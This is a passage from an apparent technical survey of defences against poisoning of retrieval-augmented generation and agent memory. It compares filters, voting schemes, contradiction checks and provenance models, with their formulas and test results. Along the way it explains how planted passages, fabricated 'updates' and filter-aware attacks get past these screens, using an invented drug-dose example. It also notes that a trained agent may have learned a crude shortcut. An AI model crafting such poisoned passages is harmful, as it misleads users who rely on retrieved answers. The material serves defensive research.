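| Range of questions | How many sample questions retrieve the document | Poison targets very few questions | An honest page about a rare drug |

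Perplexity needs a formula. For a text of n tokens, which are words or parts of words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The operator measures clean documents, sets a cut-off near the top of their range and removes anything above it. This works against the meaningless strings that some attackers optimise for the retriever. It can't work against passages written by GPT-4, because language models produce the words that language models consider likely. An honest table of chemical names may well score worse than the planted blog page.

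RAGuard, the system in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), retrieves more documents than usual and combines perplexity with text similarity to decide which to remove. Neither measure would flag a single poisoned passage that is fluent and resembles the legitimate ones.

High similarity to the question is also poor evidence of poisoning. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) points out that poisoned documents and relevant clean ones both lie close to the question in the embedding space, so a filter that uses only embeddings risks confusing them.

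*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a method for checking the range of questions that retrieve a document. The operator runs many sample questions and removes documents that appear for only a few of them. This check would miss a malicious document written to appear for many questions. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, planted a rule in a simulated military control system and packed it with words common to many commands. The rule reached the top three results for 17 of 20 commands.

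### A screen that stopped none of 360 falsehoods

Aegis, the agent memory system that Karunanidhi tested with planted memories, screens every text before storing it. The screen has four stages, any of which can flag a text.

1. Input validation checks length, structure and encoding.
2. A secrets detector looks for passwords, access keys, card numbers and personal data.
3. Injection rules look for attempts to override instructions, change the model's role or send data out.
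4. An optional language model classifies texts that come from untrusted or unknown channels, that other agents will share, or that triggered the injection rules. If its confidence is 0.8 or higher, the system refuses the text.

Karunanidhi tested the stages on 263 direct injections, which are addressed openly to the model, and 250 indirect ones, which are hidden in material such as a tool's output. The test also included 339 harmless texts containing words that often trigger detectors.

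| Stages in use | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1–2 | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| 1–4 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a recall of 0.832 on indirect injections and a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent, but these come from different set-ups. The recall of 0.832 requires the language model, which brings the false-positive rate to 3.5 percent. Without the model, the false-positive rate is 1.5 percent and recall is 0.62. In that set-up, the secrets detector caught all 155 of the detected injections, because they contained strings that looked like passwords or keys, and the injection rules caught none.

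It is still a competent screen by current standards. Two widely used detectors built on DeBERTa, a small language model, caught about 66 percent of the indirect injections and flagged 42.8 percent of the harmless texts. Claude Haiku 4.5, the language model from the fourth stage, caught 93.2 percent when used alone, which is more than the pipeline caught, with the same false positive rate of 3.5 percent. The advantage of the first three stages is speed, since they take tens of microseconds per text, while the DeBERTa detectors take about 200 milliseconds.

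The screen refused none of the 360 plausible false memories. The language model may still have flagged some of them, because the system stores any memory flagged with a confidence below 0.8.

### Whether a falsehood shows in the text

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not have helped. A planted memory that says the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the real number is 20, would be true of someone who had 15, so a screen that reads only the text can't tell whether it is false. The screen would need the real number, and a system that already had that number wouldn't need the memory. Karunanidhi uses this argument to extend the finding to other screens but didn't test them, and didn't try an attacker who adapts to the screen.

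The argument holds when a falsehood is well written and the screen examines only that text. Otherwise, the screen has more evidence to use.

- Some falsehoods contradict themselves. If the planted blog page gives a maximum of 80 mg and then describes this as two 20 mg tablets, simple arithmetic exposes it. A careful attacker will check the sums.
- Careless attacks can leave traces of how the attacker made them. In the planted memory, the user asks how many playlists they have and the assistant tells them, whereas a real user would more likely mention the number in passing. A rule could look for this, but it would detect this attacker's habit rather than falsehood, and honest questions would trigger it too.
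- Outside facts help when they exist. Patil's comparison of tax figures across official sources is one example. Another is AstuteRAG, a defence that has the language model compare retrieved passages with its own knowledge. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues with one planted passage per question, it cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.2 from between 62 and 77 percent to 8 percent on all three datasets. On the much weaker Mistral-7B, 75 to 86 percent of attacks still succeeded. No model's training data contain the number of playlists in a private account.
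- Earlier documents can reveal a conflict. If the memory already contains the number 20, a new text that gives 15 disagrees with it. But facts change, and 78 of the 500 questions in the benchmark that Karunanidhi used are about facts that the user later updated. A contradiction check finds the disagreement without settling which side is right.

### Clusters of similar passages

When attackers plant several passages for one question, the passages tend to resemble one another because they all support the same false answer, and a screen can measure that similarity. TrustRAG relies on this. According to Solanki and colleagues, its first stage finds suspicious documents using k-means, a method that sorts documents into a fixed number of groups around central points. A language model then resolves conflicts between the remaining documents and its own knowledge. RAGDefender also filters documents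 by looking for groups of similar passages.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, give a full account of such a filter, which makes no extra calls to a language model.

1. Retrieve ten documents instead of five. If two have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, keep only the higher-ranked one.
2. Compute an embedding of length 1 for each document and find the distance to its nearest neighbour.
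3. Sort these distances, find the largest gap between consecutive values and take its midpoint as the threshold. If the threshold is above 0.702, form no clusters.
4. Treat each document as its own cluster, then keep merging the two closest clusters until none are closer than the threshold. The distance between two clusters is the average distance between their members.
5. Among clusters of three or more documents, remove the one with the highest suspicion score.

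The score for a cluster of n documents is

suspicion = r × log(n + 1) / σ

where r is the cosine similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, and σ is the average distance of its documents from that centre. Large, tight clusters close to the question score highest. The limit of 0.702 is 80 percent of the average distance between clean documents retrieved for the same question, which Jiao and colleagues measured on 300 questions.

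Across three attacks and three datasets, the assumption held in 896 of 900 cases, meaning that the planted passages were closer to one another than to the honest documents. With GuardRAG and five PoisonedRAG passages per question, the average attack success rate across six language models was 0.8 percent on Natural Questions, 4 percent on HotpotQA and 8 percent on MS MARCO. GuardRAG also removed 3 to 10 percent of the honest documents. In a test with three planted passages and Llama 2 13B, retrieving ten documents alone lowered attack success only from 76 to 74 percent, and adding the filter lowered it to 3 percent.

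### Three sets of ten documents

The dose question shows when this works. Each row of the table is a set of ten retrieved documents, with invented distances.

| Retrieved documents | Distance from each to its nearest neighbour | Threshold | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five planted passages (80 mg) | 0.32, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.485 | The five planted passages |
| and five honest documents (40 mg) | 0.61, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 | | |
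| One planted passage and nine honest documents | 0.58, 0.58, 0.61, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.65, 0.66, 0.68, 0.80 | 0.74, above the limit | None |
| Five reworded copies of a ministry press release (40 mg) | 0.32, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.485 | The five copies |
| and one planted passage with four honest documents | 0.61, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 | | |

With five planted passages, the largest gap is between 0.36 and 0.61, and its midpoint is 0.485. The planted passages merge into one cluster, all the honest documents stay separate, and the filter removes only the five planted passages.

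A single planted passage is no closer to its neighbours than the honest documents are to theirs. The largest gap is at the far end, between 0.68 and 0.80, so the threshold is above the limit and the filter keeps everything. Even with a lower threshold, the planted passage couldn't form a cluster of three by itself.

In the last set, five news sites have rewritten a press release in which the ministry confirms the 40 mg maximum. The distances are the same as in the first set, so the result is too. GuardRAG removes five correct documents and keeps the planted one, because the calculation does not depend on what the passages claim or who published them.

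Word-for-word copies would have done less harm, since the first step merges them into one. When Jiao and colleagues tested this without an attack, accuracy stayed at 90 percent after they added near-identical copies of correct passages but fell to 72 percent with reworded ones. In one of their attacked examples, about which county the town of Macungie is in, the filter removed all five planted passages and four legitimate ones, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its own knowledge.

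An attacker who knows about the filter can try to spread the planted passages out. When Jiao and colleagues divided five passages into groups of three and two, only 6 percent of attacks succeeded. The filter can remove only one cluster per question, yet it removed 99 percent of the planted passages, so the two groups must nearly always have merged. The test therefore doesn't show how well the filter handles groups that stay apart. In a stronger attack, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the filter to choose the five least concentrated, and 23 percent of attacks succeeded.

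### Outliers from an honest majority

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption: it treats the largest group of documents as trustworthy and removes those that differ from it.

An encoder reads the question alone and then with each document, and the change in its internal numbers becomes that document's vector. RAGSentinel keeps the dimensions that respond most, shortens unusually long vectors and subtracts the average of all the vectors, which removes what the documents have in common because they share a topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors:

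c = the x that minimises Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

Here zᵢ is the vector of document i. A few extreme vectors can shift an average a lot, but they shift this median much less as long as they are in the minority. Each document's score combines its distance from c with its distance from its nearest neighbours. RAGSentinel sets a cut-off based on the spread of the scores and passes at most half of the documents to the model.

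The filter was tested with three language models, three datasets and three types of attack. With one planted document in ten, attacks succeeded on 3 to 11 percent of questions, compared with 24 to 65 percent without a defence. The attack success rate stayed below 14 percent with two planted documents, but with four or more the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. When there was no attack, the filter lowered accuracy on MS MARCO from 86 to 72 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but didn't lower it for Mistral-7B.

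Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every planted document under certain conditions. One is an honest majority, which means that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted. But the majority also has to agree closely, and every planted document has to be clearly separate from it. For k retrieved documents, of which k′ are planted, one of the requirements is

r₀ > k / (k − 2k′) × Δ

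where Δ is the largest distance between any two honest vectors, and r₀ is a lower bound on the length of their average. With ten documents, the factor before Δ is 1.25 for one planted document and 5 for four.

This requirement is stricter than it looks. RAGSentinel subtracts the average from the ten vectors, so they add up to zero. With one planted document, the average of the nine honest vectors is exactly one-ninth as long as the planted vector. The requirement then holds only if no two honest vectors are further apart than about 9 percent of the planted vector's length. Honest vectors are probably seldom that close together, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

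Quan and colleagues also tried three attacks designed around the filter's steps, which raised the attack success rate only slightly, to 11 percent on HotpotQA. The attackers in these tests couldn't query the encoder, but RAGSentinel's default encoder is freely available, so an attacker who guessed which encoder the operator used could test passages against it.

The honest majority can also be out of date. When the ministry changes the maximum dose, its new guideline is the outlier until more documents give the new dose, and the filter is likely to remove it.

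### Learning what clean documents look like

One-class detection uses only clean examples. The operator fits a boundary around their embeddings, and the screen removes anything that falls outside. This suits small collections with a regular form, such as the 60 rules in the military system that Solanki and colleagues studied, which fall into three categories. Their defence, CLD-KB, uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for fitting such a boundary, and adds a check on the categories:

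spread = largest d(c) − smallest d(c)

Here d(c) is the distance from a rule to its nearest neighbour in category c. A genuine rule is close to its own category and far from the others, so its spread is large. The planted rules mixed vocabulary from all three categories and were about equally far from each. CLD-KB removes a rule if its spread is below 0.17 or the SVM rejects it.

CLD-KB replaces the documents it screens out. It retrieves ten candidates, checks them in ranked order and stops when three have passed. The model therefore gets three rules unless more than seven candidates fail, though the replacements match the command less well.

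CLD-KB caught all 24 planted rules and removed none of the 60 genuine ones, but these perfect scores are weak evidence. Solanki and colleagues set the spread cut-off midway between the values they had observed for genuine and planted rules, so this part of the defence used known poison. They also tested the screen on the same genuine rules they had fitted it to.

The SVM's settings also suggest that it would accept the 60 rules it was fitted to and reject almost any other text, including a legitimate new rule. It measures the similarity of two texts as exp(−0.1 × squared distance). After the rescaling that Solanki and colleagues describe, the squared distance between two different rules averages about 1,560, so their similarity is practically zero. CLD-KB also permanently deletes whatever it rejects. An operator who adds documents regularly would have to refit the boundary each time and review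 rejected documents before deleting them.

### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG limits the influence of planted documents without identifying them. The language model answers the question several times, each time from a single document or a small group, and the system then combines the answers, in the simplest case by a vote. A planted document can therefore affect only one of the answers.

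This makes a certificate possible, a proof that no text the attacker could write would change the outcome. Suppose that V honest documents support the correct answer and W support the most popular wrong one. If at most k′ of the retrieved documents are planted, they can add at most k′ votes to a wrong answer, so the correct answer is certain to win when

V > W + k′

In an example vote among ten documents on the maximum dose, three are planted. Of the other seven, five give 40 mg, one gives an outdated 30 mg and one gives no dose. The planted documents can bring 30 mg up to four votes or 80 mg up to three, so 40 mg wins either way. If five of the ten are planted, they can force a tie even when the other five all give 40 mg.

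The certificate therefore holds only if the retriever returns no more than a certain number of planted documents and enough honest documents that each contain the answer. Either condition can fail. When Jiao and colleagues planted five passages among ten, attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded 62 to 76 percent of the time despite RobustRAG. Zhang and colleagues found that truly relevant texts are often scarce, so there might be only one honest passage to outvote a single planted one.

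Reading documents separately also makes it harder to answer questions that require combining facts from several of them, such as those in HotpotQA. In Quan and colleagues' tests without an attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 71–76 percent to 55–57 percent.

### Defences against one planted document

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested these defences under harder conditions, with one planted passage among five retrieved documents. In their own attack, DenialRAG, the planted passage names the correct answer and explains why older sources supposedly got it wrong. The table shows its success rate in percent, averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with 100 questions from each.

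| Language model | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 56 | 24 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 26 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 49 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74 | 41 | 14 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 41 | 20 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 52 | 26 | 7 | 51 |

RobustRAG gave the most consistent protection, as expected from a design that gives each passage only one vote. It was weakest on HotpotQA, where attacks on Llama 3.1 8B still succeeded 42 percent of the time. This may be because few legitimate documents there could answer the question alone, while the planted passage always did. Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't report how accurate the defended systems were without an attack, so some of the low attack success rates may come from systems that often gave no useful answer.

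TrustRAG roughly halved the success of DenialRAG, but its clustering stage has no group to find when only one passage is planted, so most of the benefit probably came from the later comparison with the model's own knowledge. TrustRAG did much less against CorruptRAG, which presents the false answer as a recent update. A model can't easily use old knowledge to reject a claim that the facts have changed. On GPT-5.2, CorruptRAG succeeded on 80 to 91 percent of questions without a defence and on 69 to 74 percent with TrustRAG.

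Retrieving additional clean documents didn't make the planted passage less effective. On Natural Questions, the DenialRAG attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 87 percent of the time when the model was given only the planted passage, and 93 percent of the time when it was also given 19 clean passages.

Results for the same defence can differ widely between studies. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested TrustRAG with one PoisonedRAG passage, HotpotQA questions and a version of Mistral-7B, and found that it lowered attack success only from 73 to 70 percent. Quan and colleagues, who retrieved ten documents instead of five, measured a fall from 60 to 17 percent. An operator can't tell from either figure how the filter would perform on another collection, so independent re-measurements such as Kumar and Sahaym's are useful.

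## Screening documents with learned provenance and conflict models

GuardRAG removed five correct documents in the press-release example because it measured how similar the passages were, not what they claimed. A trained model can compare the claims. Some learned screens are trained on documents labelled as poisoned or clean, while others use general models trained without such labels.

| Type of model | What it learns from | What it outputs | Needs labelled poison |
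|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Pairs of sentences that people have labelled as agreeing, contradicting or neither | Probability that two texts contradict each other | No |
| General language model | Large amounts of ordinary text | A judgement, such as whether a conflict looks like an update | No |
| Agent trained on provenance | Synthetic cases with known sources | A verdict and a count of separate sources | No |
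| Supervised poison filter | Documents marked as poisoned or clean | A suspicion score for each document | Yes |
| Activation or attention detector | A language model's internal numbers as it reads poisoned and clean documents | A suspicion score for each document or answer | Usually |

### The largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, uses a six-step method to look for the largest group of retrieved documents that don't contradict one another.

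1. The language model answers the question from each document alone. If a document has nothing relevant, the model replies "I don't know" and the system drops that document.
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers and marks a pair as contradictory if the probability of contradiction is at least 0.5.
3. The system draws a graph with one point per document and a line between any two whose answers contradict.
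4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set.
5. If several sets tie, it keeps the one whose best document ranks highest in the search results. If they share that document, it compares the next best, and so on.
6. The language model answers the question again from the full text of the documents in that set.

The NLI model compares short answers to the same question, which is easier than comparing whole documents. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that one widely used NLI model gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated texts.

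Suppose the system retrieves five documents for the dose question, including two planted blogs. Each blog contradicts all three honest documents, so the graph has six lines. The system keeps the honest documents because their set of three is larger than the blogs' set of two. The table shows how easily this result can change.

| Documents, highest-ranked first | Largest consistent sets | Set the system keeps |
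|---|---|---|
| Blog A (80 mg), news report (40 mg), forum post (40 mg), guideline (40 mg), blog B (80 mg) | News report, forum post and guideline | News report, forum post and guideline |
| The same, but the forum post gives no dose | Blogs A and B; news report and guideline | Blogs A and B |
| The same as the first, but the NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between the news report and the guideline | Blogs A and B; news report and forum post; forum post and guideline | Blogs A and B |
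| The same as the first, but blog C (80 mg) replaces the forum post | Blogs A, B and C | Blogs A, B and C |

In the second and third rows, the tie goes to the planted blogs because blog A ranks first. Ranking by the hand-set priors instead of similarity would put the guideline first and settle both ties correctly. In the last row, the planted blogs agree with each other and outnumber the honest documents, so the screen removes every correct document, including the guideline, which the model would otherwise have read.

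### What the guarantee requires

Shen and colleagues prove that if the NLI model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest documents. They also assume that the honest documents all agree and that each contradicts every malicious one.

A second theorem allows for mistakes. Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the NLI model reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a malicious one. The theorem requires that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, and that

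ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant below 1/2, and δ is a constant below 1. The chance that a malicious document enters the largest set then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

With eight honest documents, two malicious ones and μ = 1/4, ε₁ has to be below about 3 percent and ε₂ below about 23 percent. Even then the theorem guarantees very little, because one term in the proof's bound on the failure rate is already 75 percent. The bound is useful only for dozens of documents, but the NLI model has to be more accurate as the number of documents grows. For 80 honest documents, ε₁ would have to be below about 0.3 percent. The proof also treats the model's mistakes as independent, although wording that causes a mistake in one comparison may well cause mistakes in others.

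Simulations are more informative about small sets. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5 percent and ε₂ at 20 or 40 percent. Malicious documents almost never entered a largest set unless more than about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

In the main experiments, the researchers replaced one of ten search results with a false text. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current events.

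| Method | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, poison ranked 1st | RealtimeQA, poison ranked 10th | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, poison ranked 1st | Natural Questions, poison ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 45 | 55 | 67 | 59 | 64 |
| AstuteRAG | 60 | 39 | 54 | 59 | 57 | 57 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 66 | 64 | 66 |

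ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack. It also suits longer answers better than RobustRAG, because the model writes the final answer from whole documents. Short biographies written by GPT-4o mini scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG.

The search rank is the method's only information about sources. Shen and colleagues argue that it is a good signal because search engine companies have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. In their experiments, however, they replaced Google's order with one from a model that scores relevance, because Google had cut the text of many results short. An attacker can fairly easily make a document look relevant to such a model.

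The method also relies on correct answers being more common in retrieved documents than they are. On average, only 26 percent of the documents for RealtimeQA, 31 percent for Natural Questions and 19 percent for TriviaQA contained the correct answer word for word. That leaves two or three documents in ten to outnumber the malicious ones. For tests with several malicious documents, the researchers replaced the unhelpful documents with paraphrases of helpful ones. ReliabilityRAG then answered about 52 percent of RealtimeQA questions correctly with four malicious documents in ten, compared with about 26 percent for RobustRAG. A real search would seldom return six honest documents that all contain the answer. If no honest document contains it, a single planted document is the largest consistent set.

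Checking every subset takes milliseconds for 20 documents but becomes impractical for 50. For larger collections, the system draws 20 random samples of two documents each, answers the question from each sample and builds the graph from those 20 answers. Each document's sampling weight is 0.9 times that of the document ranked above it. This version still performed decently when 20 of the 50 documents were malicious, but those were the 20 lowest-ranked, which together have less than 4 percent of the total weight. Five planted documents at the top of the list would have 41 percent, and about two-thirds of the samples would contain at least one of them.

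### How well models detect conflicts

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, tested how reliably a language model notices that documents disagree. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The severity of the conflict is

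contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

For the original four documents, the claim that the maximum dose is 40 mg has a severity of 1/4. The claim "Most sources give 40 mg, but one gives 80 mg" has a severity of zero, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. The measure therefore rewards answers that acknowledge disagreement.

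The test set had 2,293 claims, with documents that contained planted falsehoods, ambiguous names or differences of opinion. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 90 percent of the conflicts, and 98 percent of those it reported matched the labels. It did worst on ambiguous questions, where it caught 84 percent. In one example, sources gave different populations for the same town because they came from different years.

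The researchers examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the test set's labels, some of them because the answer had changed. In another 11, a document contradicted itself. Six were faulty inferences, and the other 5 were confusions between people or things. The model's accuracy is therefore probably higher than the published figures.

Strong current models can thus detect most contradictions, but honest documents also contradict each other. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues cite an earlier finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. A screen that removed a document whenever it found a contradiction would therefore discard many honest documents.

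Asking the model to handle conflicts itself doesn't help much. On 100 controversial questions, 51.3 percent of the claims in GPT-5.4 mini's answers were in conflict. Asking for a balanced answer reduced this to 50.4 percent, and a stronger instruction reduced it to 50.2 percent.

### Telling an update from a falsehood

When a new document gives a maximum dose of 80 mg and older ones give 40 mg, the official advice may have changed or someone may be lying. To distinguish these cases, *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels each pair of conflicting claims as a genuine update, manipulation of the first claim, manipulation of the second claim, or unresolved. It applies a general language model, without further training, to the retrieved text alone, so it doesn't account for the sources' reputations.

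The language model first extracts each claim with an exact quotation. It then gives scores from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, for how clearly the text puts the two claims in order of time, how well it documents an event that caused the change, and how well other evidence supports each claim. Two formulas combine these scores:

update score = order × event

manipulation score = 1 − average support

The average covers up to two kinds of support: whether several passages independently back the claim, and whether nearby facts are compatible with it. The system selects the highest-scoring explanation if its score is at least 0.75 and leads the next by at least 0.25. Otherwise, the conflict stays unresolved. With more than two claims, the system also drops labels that are inconsistent with one another.

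Two versions of the planted blog might score as follows. The scores are invented, and the 40 mg claim has good support in both cases.

| Planted text | Update score | Manipulation score for 80 mg | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls 40 mg outdated and cites "the latest data" | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 | 1 − (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.88 | 80 mg manipulated |
| Describes an invented revision with a date and a committee | 1 × 1 = 1.00 | 1 − (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.50 | Genuine update |

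When a newer claim is a genuine update of an older one, the system keeps both and marks the older one as historical. It removes a manipulated claim from the main evidence but stores it for inspection. If the conflict is unresolved, it rejects any answer that presents one side without disclosing the conflict.

EvoTrustRAG had a macro-F1 of 79.1 on 2,400 constructed conflicts, compared with 72.2 for the best existing method. It misclassified 7.4 percent of manipulated claims as genuine updates, and this error rate rose as the attacks became more elaborate.

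| What the attacker adds at each stage | EvoTrustRAG's error | Lowest error among four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Varied wording | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| An invented date or event | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Compatible false details | 12.1% | 24.7% |
| Text optimised for the retriever and the scoring criteria | 16.0% | 31.2% |

Under the strongest attack, the system gave the attacker's answer 23.1 percent of the time. Its caution also meant that it answered only 82.7 percent of questions. The main figures come from cases in which the retriever found at least one honest alternative. *EvoTrustRAG* acknowledges that the system can't recover the truth when every retrieved document makes the same false claim.

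Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, study false updates from the attacker's side. A PURPOSE passage keeps the established facts and adds an invented recent event that changes the answer. In their example, the passage says that Tim Cook has stepped down as head of Apple and names a false successor. On a scale from 0 (no conflict with established facts) to 3 (direct conflict), PURPOSE passages averaged 1.15 on Natural Questions and PoisonedRAG passages averaged 2.70.

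They tested the attack on AstuteRAG and two other defences that resolve conflicts. FaithfulRAG checks the passages against the model's own knowledge fact by fact, and MADAM-RAG has several copies of the model debate them. The table shows the percentage of attacks with one planted passage that succeeded on Natural Questions, including those where the reply treats both answers as plausible.

| Language model | No defence | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
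|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | 61 | 80 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 11 | 76 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76 | 32 | 78 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 71 | 81 | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60 | 19 | 79 | 26 |

FaithfulRAG gave almost no protection and sometimes made the attack more effective. AstuteRAG worked well with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus but poorly with DeepSeek and Llama, although with Llama it had limited a single PoisonedRAG passage to an 8 percent success rate. MADAM-RAG's low attack success rate with GPT-5.2 is weak evidence of protection, because with that model it answered only 36 percent of questions correctly without an attack.

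AstuteRAG's success with GPT-5.2 also calls for some caution because Natural Questions mostly covers long-established facts, so a model does well on it by rejecting reports of change. The experiment didn't test whether the same system accepts genuine changes that happened after the model's training. Rejecting a real reduction in a drug dose could be as harmful as accepting a false increase.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) similarly combines a supposed change in the facts with a claim that several sources agree on it. Both attacks put the evidence for the update inside the planted text. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking whether an update is traceable, verifiable and valid for the time in question. In the dose example, the system would look for the revision on the ministry's page before accepting the blog's account.

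### One source counted several times

*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents mistake repeated evidence for corroboration when they search a graph of linked evidence. An agent can reach one experiment through its results, its conclusion and a table, and may count it three times.

The researchers created 800 claims about fictional things, with evidence for and against each one. They varied the number of sources separately from the number of paths leading to each source, giving five conditions.

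| Condition | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against the claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One source, one path | One source, one path | Mixed |
| C2 | One source, five paths | One source, one path | Mixed |
| C3 | Five sources, one path each | One source, one path | Supported |
| C4 | One source, one path | Five sources, one path each | Refuted |
| C2R | One source, one path | One source, five paths | Mixed |

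In a simpler test with only supporting evidence, Qwen3-4B's confidence in a claim rose from 87.5 to 95.0 percent when the number of paths to the same study increased from one to five. Its confidence was only slightly higher, at 95.4 percent, with five separate studies. GPT-5 mini did better, becoming less confident with repeated paths and more confident with separate studies. When agents explored the graph themselves, the share of steps spent on evidence they had already seen was 6 to 39 percentage points higher in C2 than in C1 across all four models.

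The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on 500 of the synthetic cases, 100 from each condition. The agent tried each case four times, and the training reinforced the attempts with the highest reward:

R = verdict + 0.4 × count + 0.4 × coverage − 0.4 × echo − 0.05 × cost

The verdict term is 1 if the agent is right and −1 if it is wrong. Count measures how accurately the agent reports the number of sources, and coverage measures how many of the reachable sources it visited. Echo is the share of steps that returned to a source it had already seen, and cost is the share of its step allowance it used.

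Training raised accuracy on new synthetic claims by 41.5 percentage points and cut the share of repeated steps by 36.9 points. But the trained agent also stopped earlier. In C3, it visited about a third of the six sources, compared with more than four-fifths for the untrained model.

An agent could do well on the test's three conditions, C1, C2 and C3, with a crude rule: visit two sources at random, report their verdict if they agree and answer "mixed" if they don't. This would be right in every C1 and C2 case and in two-thirds of C3 cases. The trained agent took about two steps on average, so it may have learned a similar rule.

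The improvement didn't carry over to SciFact, a set of real scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts. The agent still repeated itself less, but its accuracy fell. Only ten of the 188 claims had more than one evidence document, so counting separate sources rarely mattered. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn to stop repeating itself and still miss information it needs.

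They also tried grouping all the paths from one source before the agent saw them, which needed no training. The trained agent was only about four percentage points more accurate, so an operator with good provenance records could probably get most of the benefit from grouping alone. Both approaches rely on correct source identifiers, which GraphEcho supplies. Neither would detect that four documents were copies of the same blog if the system had recorded them under four publishers.

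### Detectors trained on poison

A supervised filter learns from documents marked as poisoned or clean and gives each new document a suspicion score. Because real poisoned documents are hard to collect, developers usually generate them with a known attack. The filter may then learn patterns specific to that attack, such as repeating the question at the start of the passage, and miss falsehoods written in another way. It can also flag too many harmless texts, as the DeBERTa detectors did in Karunanidhi's tests.

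Other detectors need access to the language model's internals while it processes the retrieved passages. An activation detector trains a small classifier on the model's activations, which may differ when a passage contradicts something the model learned in training. It can't distinguish a passage that gives a false dose from one that gives a correct dose revised after training. An attention detector looks for a passage with an unusually strong influence on the answer. This signal is ambiguous when good evidence is scarce, because a legitimate passage will also have a strong influence if it is the only one that contains the answer.

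### Several signals in one score

A screen can also combine weak signals. Giri and colleagues built an agent that computes a trust score for each answer:

T = 0.40 × F + 0.35 × C + 0.25 × (1 − P)

F measures how strongly the retrieved documents support the answer, according to an NLI model, and C measures how well the documents agree. P estimates the probability of poisoning from five signals: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and embeddings far from the others. The researchers set the weights by hand. The agent treats an answer as unreliable if T is below 0.5.

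In this formula, even a P of 1 lowers the score by only 0.25, so a badly contaminated answer could still pass. The agent therefore reduces T further when P is above 0.7. For example, an answer with T = 0.59 and P = 0.9 scores 0.43 and fails.

The tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, and Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers. Each run had 85 clean samples and 15 poisoned ones.

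| Type of poison | Poisoned samples caught | Difference in average trust score between clean and poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 100% | 0.498 |
| Added contradiction | 53% | 0.311 |
| Subtle weakening, such as a false qualifier | 20% | 0.149 |
| Swapped name or number | 0% | 0.053 |
| Mixture of the four | 40% | 0.225 |

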